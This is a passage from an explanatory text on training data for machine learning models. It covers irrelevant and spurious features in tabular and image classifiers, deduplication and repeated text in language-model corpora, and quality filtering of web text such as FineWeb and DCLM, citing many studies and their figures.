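The other result concerns rotation-invariant methods. Each row of a table corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per column. A method is rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same after any rotation applied to all the training and test points. With two columns, for example, a 45-degree rotation replaces the columns with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Logistic regression with L2 regularisation is rotation-invariant, and so are most support vector machines and ordinary neural networks with random starting parameters. Decision trees and methods with L1 regularisation are not, because they treat each column separately.

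Rotation invariance is a handicap when only a few columns matter. The method has no preference for the original columns over mixtures of them, so it must first work out from the examples which direction in the space is relevant. Ng proved that for every rotation-invariant method there is a problem in which one column decides the label by a simple threshold, and yet

examples needed ≥ constant × (number of features) / (permitted error rate)

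Going from 10 columns to 1,000 multiplies the number of features by 100 but only triples its logarithm. The second result is a worst case, so a rotation-invariant method may do much better on a particular table. The result also does not cover the convolutional networks used for X-rays, which detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and so depend on the pixels' original arrangement.

Ng also compared the two penalties in a simulation with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. As irrelevant features were added, the error stayed low with L1 regularisation, but with L2 it quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

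### Trees, neural networks and TabPFN

Real-world tabular datasets contain many nearly useless columns. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) removed the least important half of the columns from classification datasets, and the test accuracy of boosted decision trees hardly changed. Trees trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative rather than redundant.

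Removing uninformative columns narrowed the trees' lead over ordinary neural networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. When Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated the data, which mixes the columns together, the neural networks beat the trees. A tree can separate small flats from large ones with one threshold on floor area, but after a rotation it needs many small steps to approximate the same boundary. Networks that first process each column separately are not rotation-invariant, and uninformative columns harmed their performance less.

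Tabular foundation models have become better at handling irrelevant features. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that the first version of the TabPFN model got worse when uninformative columns were added, while a tree-based method stayed about the same. It suggests including more such columns in the artificial tables used for pretraining. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced the second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on around 100 million artificial tables and report that it is robust to unimportant features.

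A later test supports this. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN 1,500 training rows with two informative columns and added random columns to increase the total from 4 to 512. The c-statistic remained high and stable. However, the test tables were artificial, as were the tables the model had learned from.

On real data, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tested 26 ways of preparing the columns, including four that remove redundant ones. For classification, the best of these raised F1 by a median of 1.21 percentage points with the first version of TabPFN but only 0.25 points with the third. None of the 13 tables had more than 41 features, so the study provides little evidence about very wide tables. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that reordering the columns or rows, an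 irrelevant change, also shifted TabPFN's predictions slightly.

None of these methods protects against a spurious feature that predicts the label in the training data. L1 regularisation keeps such a feature, and a decision tree splits on it.

### Birds on the wrong background

To study spurious features under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of the images:

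| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough images to measure each group's accuracy.

A standard network classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% when Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their shares of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The generalisation gap was therefore 2.7 percentage points on average and 40 points for the worst group.

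Early stopping, which helps against random label errors, made this worse. After a single pass through the training data, the network correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images and 6.7% of its test images. This suggests it had learned to use the background but had not yet memorised the exceptions.

### Why memorising exceptions can be cheaper

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why a network that could learn to recognise the birds may rely on the background instead. The explanation applies to overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example.

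Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of birds, and the background matches the bird in 950 of them. The background is always easy to recognise, but some birds are blurred or half hidden, so a general rule based on the bird is right for only 90% of the images. To reach zero training error, the network must memorise every image that its general rule gets wrong.

| General rule | Images to memorise | Error on new images with a matching background | Error on new images with the wrong background | Average error, same mix |
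|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 50 | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Bird | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The background rule requires memorising half as many images as the bird rule. Its average error is also lower, so it would score better on an ordinary test set. If the developer discards 900 of the matching images, 50 matching and 50 contradictory ones remain. The background rule then requires memorising 50 images, compared with only about 10 for the bird rule.

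The number of memorised images matters because of how training chooses between solutions with zero training error. In the linear models that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, training tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Each image has random details that hardly overlap with those of other images. The model can attach the right label to these details without changing its other predictions, but doing so adds to the sum. When the background is a much clearer signal than the bird, this gives

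- background rule: sum of squares ≤ constant + constant × (number of exceptions)
- bird rule: sum of squares ≥ constant × (number of all examples)

Training therefore favours the background rule if the exceptions are rare enough. The proof also covers models that combine both signals. It shows that if at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the examples in the group where it performs worst.

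Experiments showed a similar effect with far more exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. They weighted the examples so that each group, defined by hair colour and sex, counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. Larger networks fitted all the training images and did better on average, but their error on the worst group exceeded 60%.

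Equal weighting did not prevent this, since it has little effect on a network that fits every training example. Memorising the exceptions also does little to help the network classify similar new images, unlike memorising the rare but typical cases in Feldman's theory.

### Balancing the groups and retraining the last layer

One remedy is to discard images until all the groups are as small as the smallest. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data. Their average errors were about the same, at 11.1% for the large network and 11.3% for the small one.

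Another method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. It hardly helps once a network fits every training example, so Sagawa and colleagues combined it with early stopping or a stronger penalty on large parameters.

A third remedy retrains only the last layer of the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that networks that rely on the background still learn to recognise the bird. A network trained on Waterbirds classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly on ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94% on grey. The hidden layers contained the information needed to recognise the bird, but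 the last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced the last layer with one trained on a small dataset with groups of equal size.

The table compares worst-group test accuracy with and without each remedy. The results for discarding data come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

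| Remedy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with early stopping | 60.0% → 86.0% | 41.1% → 88.3% |
| Discarding images to equalise groups | 85.5% → 89.1% | 79.7% → 85.6% |
| Retraining the last layer | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |

The starting points differ because the papers tuned their standard networks differently, so the gains cannot be compared between rows. Idrissi and colleagues chose even the standard network's settings by its worst-group performance on a validation set, which explains much of its high starting point. When they chose settings by average performance instead, worst-group test accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 percentage points across four datasets.

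The remedies can also lower average performance. Retraining the last layer reduced average test accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify the bird as long as the two usually match. All three remedies require someone to know the spurious feature and label it in at least some of the images, but at Mount Sinai nobody had noticed the inverted colours before training.

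Results on medical data are less encouraging. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the last layer could help the worst-performing group, but the model remained susceptible to spurious features.

### Training on several hospitals

Training on images from several hospitals helps only if an image's hospital does not predict its label. In the pneumonia experiment, the network trained on hospitals with equal disease rates scored about the same on new patients from those hospitals (0.739) as on patients in Indiana (0.732). A developer can equalise the rates by discarding images, as in the bird example.

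Another approach is to train a network to ignore a known spurious feature. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which differs between very ill patients and those who can stand. The resulting network performed better than a standard one on X-rays from outside hospitals.

### Shortcuts in pretrained models

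Pretraining on a large, varied collection of images does not by itself prevent shortcuts. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA in the table above were all pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a network trained on ImageNet on nine broad classes of objects. It classified 92% of the objects correctly on a black background, but only 86% when the background came from another picture chosen at random.

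Networks trained on ImageNet also tend to rely on texture more than shape. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard network classified it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Some shortcuts therefore lie in earlier layers. Test accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% when only the last layer was retrained, and to 60.3% when the whole network was trained on the altered images.

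These networks are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results do not show how often current models take such shortcuts. The newer tests of TabPFN do not show this either. Hu and Ghelichi added up to 128 columns derived from the two informative ones, and the c-statistic stayed high. But the added columns were related to the label in the test data as well as in the training data, so relying on them did no harm. A test for shortcuts would have to break that relationship in the test data, as Waterbirds does with image backgrounds.

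## Repeated text in the training data of language models

Duplicates did little harm in the experiments of Budach and colleagues, who spread the copies fairly evenly over the rows of their tables. Web text is duplicated far less evenly. Most passages occur once, but a few occur tens of thousands of times, and a language model trains on every copy.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four collections of English text that researchers often use to train or test language models:

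| Collection | Contents | Documents with near-copies | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 360 million web pages | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews | 31 million news articles | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 30 million sentences of news commentary | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B | 2.9 million Wikipedia pages | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The compilers of C4 and RealNews had already removed some duplicates, but one 61-word passage about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times in C4's training set. Most groups of near-copies in C4 had only two members, but 280 had more than 5,000, and the largest had 250,933. Software had generated many of the near-copies, such as flight adverts that differ only in their cities and dates.

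### Finding copies and near-copies

Comparing every page in C4 with every other would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. Lee and colleagues avoided this with two methods, one for exact copies of passages and one for near-copies of whole documents.

The method for exact copies uses a suffix array, which is an alphabetical list of all the endings of a text. The word "banana" has six endings:

| Ending | Starts at letter |
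|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

Lee and colleagues found repeated passages by joining each collection into one long sequence and sorting its endings, where an ending runs from any token to the end of the sequence. Sorting puts endings that begin alike next to each other. In "banana", for example, the endings "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, so "ana" must occur twice in the word, starting at letters 2 and 4. Lee and colleagues looked for neighbours that shared at least their first 50 tokens and removed one of the two matching passages. For C4, building the sorted list took less than 12 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

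This method misses texts that differ in a word or two every few lines. For these, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. Take two short adverts:

- book your flight to Basel today
- book your flight to Dubrovnik today

Each contains five pairs of neighbouring words. Three of the seven distinct pairs appear in both ("book your", "your flight" and "flight to"), so the overlap, called the Jaccard index, is 3/7, or 43%.

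To estimate the overlap, a program applies a hash function, which turns each word pair into a number that looks random, and keeps only the lowest number for each advert. The two adverts have the same lowest number only if the lowest of all seven numbers belongs to one of the three shared pairs. The chance of that is 3/7, so the share of matches over many hash functions approaches the overlap.

Lee and colleagues used sequences of five words and 9,000 hash functions, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents became candidates if all 20 of their lowest numbers matched in at least one group. For documents with an overlap of J, this gives

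probability of becoming candidates = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

If two 200-word adverts differ in a single word in the middle, they share 191 of their 201 distinct five-word sequences, an overlap of 95%. The probability that two documents share at least one group of 20 numbers is 1.6% for an overlap of 60%, 30% for 70% and 99.5% for 80%. The program can look up which documents share a group, so it only has to compare those candidates directly. It counted two candidates as near-copies if their actual overlap was above 80% and they matched closely word by word.

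Some later collections combined the two methods, removing near-copies of whole documents first and repeated passages second, as *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes.

### What deduplication changed

Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

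| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training text, the model trained on the original data reproduced the rest almost word for word more than 40% of the time.

The effect on generalisation was smaller. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and its test loss is the average over held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the test loss. At a perplexity of 20, predicting the next token is as hard on average as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

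On held-out C4 pages without near-copies in the training data, models trained on deduplicated text had about the same perplexity as models trained on the original text. On pages with near-copies, the deduplicated models did worse because leakage gave the original models an unfair advantage. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages from the training data lowered the large model's perplexity by almost three points. Perplexity varied by only about one point among smaller models, but Lee and colleagues trained only one large model on each version of the data.

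Deduplication also has drawbacks, which they did not measure. Some tasks require a model to memorize text. A line that credits an author often recurs across many documents, so a deduplication program may delete the credit and leave the content.

### How recall grows with the number of copies

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped training passages by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and measured the share of each group that a model could reproduce exactly. This share grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Models reproduced some passages that had only a few copies, so deduplication cannot prevent all verbatim recall. Memorisation also increases with model size; according to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a model with ten times as many parameters memorised another 19%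 of the tested passages.

Models also generate duplicated text more often than its share of the data would suggest. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. One reason is that a model must get every token right to reproduce a passage. If copies raise the probability of each token from 80% to 92%, the probability of reproducing a 50-token passage rises roughly a thousandfold, from about 0.0014% to 1.5%.

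Feldman and Zhang score memorisation by comparing models trained with and without a single example, which is different from measuring verbatim recall. Removing one copy of a passage changes little if hundreds of others remain. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* found that the score falls as the number of near-copies rises, with a correlation of −0.39 among the roughly 38,000 examples with near-copies. A developer who uses this score to find memorised text will therefore miss the passages that a model is most likely to recite.

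### Even and uneven copying

Training minimises an average loss in which each document counts as often as it occurs. If document i has cᵢ copies, then

training loss = (sum of cᵢ × loss on document i) / (sum of cᵢ)

If every document in a dataset appears four times, the average over the dataset is the same as with one copy of each. The only difference is that the model trains on each document four times in one pass, as it would in four passes over a dataset without duplicates. If only some documents are duplicated, they count for more and the rest count for less, so the training data no longer match the text the model will process in use.

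The effective sample size from survey statistics shows how different the two cases are. Consider three ways to fill a training set of one million documents:

| Training set | Distinct documents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 250,000 documents, four copies each | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 900,000 single documents, and 1,000 with 100 copies each | 901,000 | about 92,000 |

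The third set has more than three times as many distinct documents as the second but a much smaller effective sample size. The formula is exact only for simple averages, so experiments have to show how far it applies to language models.

### Repeating the whole collection

High-quality text is limited, so developers often train on the same text for several full passes, called epochs. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to about nine billion parameters, always repeating all of the available text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

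They summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

equivalent tokens = unique tokens × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(epochs − 1)/15))]

Training a language model for four epochs on the same text is as effective as training for one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique text, so repeating the text is almost as useful as adding new text. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to 10.5 times as much unique text, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

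Extra epochs can do harm in practice, although by this formula they can at worst be useless. Muennighoff and colleagues saw such harm in their longest runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, and the loss on new text rose after too many epochs. Making the model larger also eventually raised the loss.

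Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the number of training tokens. The simplest version is

penalty = constant × (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The penalty grows with the number of parameters because a larger model can memorise more of the text. To test the formula, they trained the model that each of three formulas recommended for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations):

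| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, which treats repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute on more epochs rather than on a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the older formula, which came from another group's experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variance in loss among the runs without repetition, while constants fitted to the runs themselves explained 99%.

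Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, makes repetition less harmful. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and that with this setting the loss fell steadily as models grew. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced the harm from repetition by about 70%. It also raised the loss of models trained for a single epoch, so it helps only when there is enough repetition.

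*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a token in the second epoch was worth 87–102% of a new one, but the value of later epochs depended on the model and the data. With one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. When the amount of unique web text grew in step with model size, the best number stayed close to four. The models were trained without weight decay, so these numbers may differ under other settings.

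The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong trained some models on one section of the text several times in a row before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (another measure of how poorly a model predicts text) compared with going through the whole collection each time. Repetition also began to hurt after fewer epochs on computer code than on prose.

### Repeating a small part

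In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated only a small part of the training text. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, and in the main experiments 90% of these were unique and 10% came from a smaller repeated set. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times, performing little better than a model with 340 million parameters trained without repeats.

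Repeating a larger set a few times did less damage, as did repeating a tiny set thousands of times. The effective sample size does not predict the smaller damage from the tiny set. If repeated documents still make up 10% of the data, the effective sample size keeps shrinking as the copies concentrate on fewer documents, from about 92,000 in the example above to about 1,000 when ten documents have 10,000 copies each.

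The formula assumes that every copy affects the result equally. In a neural network, however, a text that the model already predicts almost perfectly hardly changes the parameters. Ten documents are easy to memorise, so most of their 10,000 copies have little effect. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage is worst when the model can just about memorise the repeated set but needs much of its capacity to do so. Consistent with this, the damage peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

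In one study, repeated training text did the most damage to models' ability to copy, a skill that ought to work on any text. Researchers tested copying by giving the models a paragraph from a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row, so that a model could predict the later copies from the earlier ones. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, and the text was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained without repeats. On ordinary text, the same repetition was equivalent to losing at most 15% of the parameters. The repeats also weakened induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to copy what followed it.

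Chai and Xiong compared spread-out and concentrated repeats more directly. Two of their training sets had the same share of distinct text. In a miniature version with 12 documents, counting copies, both sets would have nine distinct documents. The spread-out set would have six documents that appear once and three that appear twice, while the concentrated set would have eight that appear once and one that appears four times. The concentrated set raised the loss by only 0.004 bits per byte, so concentrating the repeats does little harm at such low numbers of copies.

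### The worst number of repeats

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment of Hernandez and colleagues with training budgets closer to current practice. Hernandez and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues scaled the number of tokens with the number of parameters, mostly using 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Their six models had between 34 and 344 million parameters.

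The text came from a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. In every run with repeats, about 90% of the tokens came from documents that occurred once and 10% from a separate pool of repeated documents. Only the size of the pool changed. Halving the pool doubled the number of copies of each document in it, so the total number of tokens and the compute stayed the same. Each repeated document had up to 20,000 copies, shuffled among the other documents. Chudnovsky and colleagues tested every model on about 150 million tokens from documents kept out of training.

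In all 25 combinations of model size and training length, the loss was highest at an intermediate number of copies. This peak loss was 1.0–4.2% higher than the loss of the same model trained without repeats. The peaks were often broad, and in some combinations the loss at the highest numbers of copies was only slightly below the peak.

Larger models reached the peak with fewer copies of a larger pool:

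| Parameters | Worst number of copies | Size of the repeated pool |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens |

Over the whole range, the number of copies that harmed performance most was roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters. It hardly depended on how long the model trained.

A rise of a few percent in the loss can represent a lot of compute, because the loss falls slowly as compute grows. To convert one into the other, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six runs without repeats:

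loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × FLOPs^(−0.317)

For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 with the full compute budget and 3.01 with two thirds of it. The difference is only 2.6%, but it means that a run with the worst number of repeats did no better than a clean run would have done with a third less compute. For the smaller models, the worst number of repeats wasted 19–26% of the compute. The copies made up a tenth of the tokens, so if they had only failed to teach the models anything, they would have wasted about 10%. They therefore also interfered with what the models learned from the other text.

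The peak is better established than the size of the loss in compute. Each setting had only one training run, but the peak appeared at every model size. The estimate of lost compute depends on a curve with three constants fitted to only six points, although leaving out any one point did not change the result for the largest model much.

It is also unclear how the results apply to larger models. Extending the trend would put the worst case at a single copy for a model with about 60 billion parameters, which makes no sense, so the trend must change before that size. Even within the tested range, the trend depends on how one counts parameters, because most of the smallest model's 34 million parameters store the vocabulary, leaving only 4.9 million for everything else. Chudnovsky and colleagues also used a tenth of the usual weight decay, and results from Lovelace and colleagues suggest that more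 would reduce the damage. All the copies were exact, whereas the duplicates left in a cleaned collection are mostly near-copies.

### Why the middle is worst

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression, so it can occur outside language models. In their example, the label is a weighted sum of many independent features, but the regression uses only some of them and is fitted by ordinary least squares. The hidden features act like noise because their contribution to the label cannot be predicted from the visible ones.

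Copies make this noise worse. The hidden contributions of 100 different examples partly cancel, so their sum is typically about ten times the size of a single one, but 100 copies of one example all have the same hidden contribution, so the sum is 100 times as large. The learner then attributes this sum to the visible features, which causes errors on new examples.

Let U and D be matrices that summarise the visible features of the single and the repeated examples, and let c be the number of copies. The test loss, relative to the loss that the hidden features make unavoidable, is

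1 + tr[(U + cD)⁻¹ (U + c²D) (U + cD)⁻¹]

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. The c² comes from the identical noise in the copies. Suppose there is only one visible feature and it is always +1 or −1. With n single examples and d repeated ones, the second term is then (n + c²d)/(n + cd)², which is exactly 1 divided by the effective sample size. In this case, concentrating the copies on fewer examples always makes things worse.

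A small pool of repeated examples can do only limited damage when there are many visible features. Each repeated example distorts the fitted rule in one direction of the feature space, so ten examples can distort at most ten directions, however many times they are copied. The table gives approximate results for 900 visible features, 900,000 single examples and 100,000 places for copies.

| Examples in the repeated pool | Copies of each | Added test loss |
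|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Repetition does the most damage when the pool of repeated examples is neither large nor tiny. A large pool affects many directions, but each example has too few copies to matter much, while a tiny pool strongly affects very few directions.

The regression explains why there is a peak but predicts its location less well. In the regression, the worst pool size is about a ninth of the number of visible features, however many single examples there are, so training on ten times as much data would multiply the worst number of copies by ten. But in the language models, the worst number of copies stayed about the same with longer training, and the worst pool size grew almost as the square of the number of parameters.

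### Different texts with the same meaning

Deduplication programs compare words, so they do not recognise a translation as a copy. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a translation still acts like a copy in training. They took 1,000 educational web pages and computed each page's gradient, the direction in which training on the page would move the model's parameters. They also computed gradients for translations of the pages into Chinese, French and German, and for versions with missing words, wrong letters or odd capitals.

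In weak models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages, because language affected the gradients more than content did. In stronger models, the gradients of a page and its altered versions were consistently more similar than those of unrelated pages. This similarity also increased during training, and it increased earlier in larger models.

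A collection can therefore contain fewer useful examples for a strong model than for a weak one. Suppose it has n documents that express K different meanings, all equally common, and let r be the similarity of the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then

effective sample = n / (1 + r(n − 1)/K)

In a set of n documents with K meanings, each document shares its meaning with (n − 1)/K others on average, and overlaps with each of them by r. With ten million documents and one million meanings, each document has about ten such others. If r is 0.1, the overlaps add up to 1, and each document counts for 1/(1 + 1), or half. If r is 0.5, they add up to 5, and each document counts for 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth.

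| Similarity r | 1 million documents | 10 million documents | 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.1 | 0.9 million | 5 million | 9.1 million |
| 0.5 | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 2.0 million |
| 1 | 0.5 million | 0.9 million | 1.0 million |

Adding documents cannot raise the effective sample above K/r unless they contain new meanings. For a model with an r of 0.5, going from 10 million to 100 million documents adds only about 0.3 million effective ones.

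Larger collections also contain more texts with similar meanings. Kazdan and colleagues used a small model to represent the meaning of each of 192 million web pages as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They drew samples of different sizes and measured the distance between each page's embedding and its nearest neighbour. As the samples grew, this distance shrank at a steady rate up to about ten million pages, then much faster. In a collection written entirely by language models, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size.

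Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to treat translations of a document like copies of it, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in. They drew training documents at random, with replacement, from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million. Small models did about as well with a small pool as with practically unlimited text, but a small pool hurt performance more as models got larger. This was partly because the larger models trained on more documents and so repeated the same pool more often.

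Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that exact repeats are a worst case. A model also learns French from a French translation of an English page, but the formula treats everything the two pages do not share as noise. The experiment therefore does not measure whether translations do harm, or how much.

To apply the formula to a real collection, a developer would need to know K, which Kazdan and colleagues estimated from how close the nearest neighbours were in a sample of the training documents. In their experiments, loss predictions were off by 0.90% on average with this estimate and by 0.77% with the true size of the pool. For documents with the same meaning but different wording, the developer would first have to measure how close known pairs, such as translations, usually are.

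## Filtering web text for language models

After a developer removes the duplicates from a collection of web pages, much of what remains is spam, navigation menus, lists of keywords and garbled text. Developers cannot test directly whether a page is relevant, because pretraining has no single task, such as detecting pneumonia in X-rays. Instead, they use rules to filter out obviously poor text, and often a classifier that scores how closely a page resembles text they consider good. They then judge the filter by training a model on the pages it keeps and testing that model on benchmarks.

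### Rules for language, repetition and punctuation

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 of these snapshots into a training set called FineWeb. They used a blocklist to remove adult sites, a language classifier to remove pages that scored below 0.65 for English, and rules to remove pages that were too repetitive or had other signs of poor text. This left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and further rules reduced this to 15 trillion.

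Penedo and colleagues tested their choices by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text. One rule, from the older C4 collection, deletes every line without punctuation at the end. It gave the largest single improvement on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but removed about 30% of the tokens. C4's other rules together did better than this rule alone and removed only about 7%. The final recipe, which *GneissWeb* (2025) lists step by step, therefore uses all of C4's quality rules except the punctuation rule.

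### Classifiers trained on reference text

Simple rules cannot distinguish a well-written advert from a well-written lesson. Penedo and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings. They kept the FineWeb pages that scored at least 3 and called the result FineWeb-Edu. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a recent model that uses this dataset, the classifier learned from 450,000 ratings and the threshold removed about 92% of FineWeb. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, whereas a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

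Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better than models trained on FineWeb on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) later compared pages with different ratings by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Models trained on pages rated 4 or 5 scored an average of 11.8 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 8.8 for models trained on pages rated 0 or 1.

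The other well-known filter of 2024 came from *DataComp-LM*, which set up a competition, DCLM, for choosing training text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Its organisers first applied the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, and removed duplicates. They then trained a simple classifier, based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and the rest examples of good text. They kept the 10% of remaining documents that most resembled the good examples. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

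The choice of good examples made a large difference. The table gives average scores over 22 tasks for models with 6.9 billion parameters, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Examples of good text | Documents kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
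| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

Models of the same size trained on the published RefinedWeb dataset, which uses no such classifier, scored 36.9. A classifier trained on poorly chosen examples can therefore be worse than none. The best examples resemble the question-and-answer format of many benchmarks, which may partly explain their advantage.

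A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on text filtered by the best classifier, with some code and mathematics added, and reached 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

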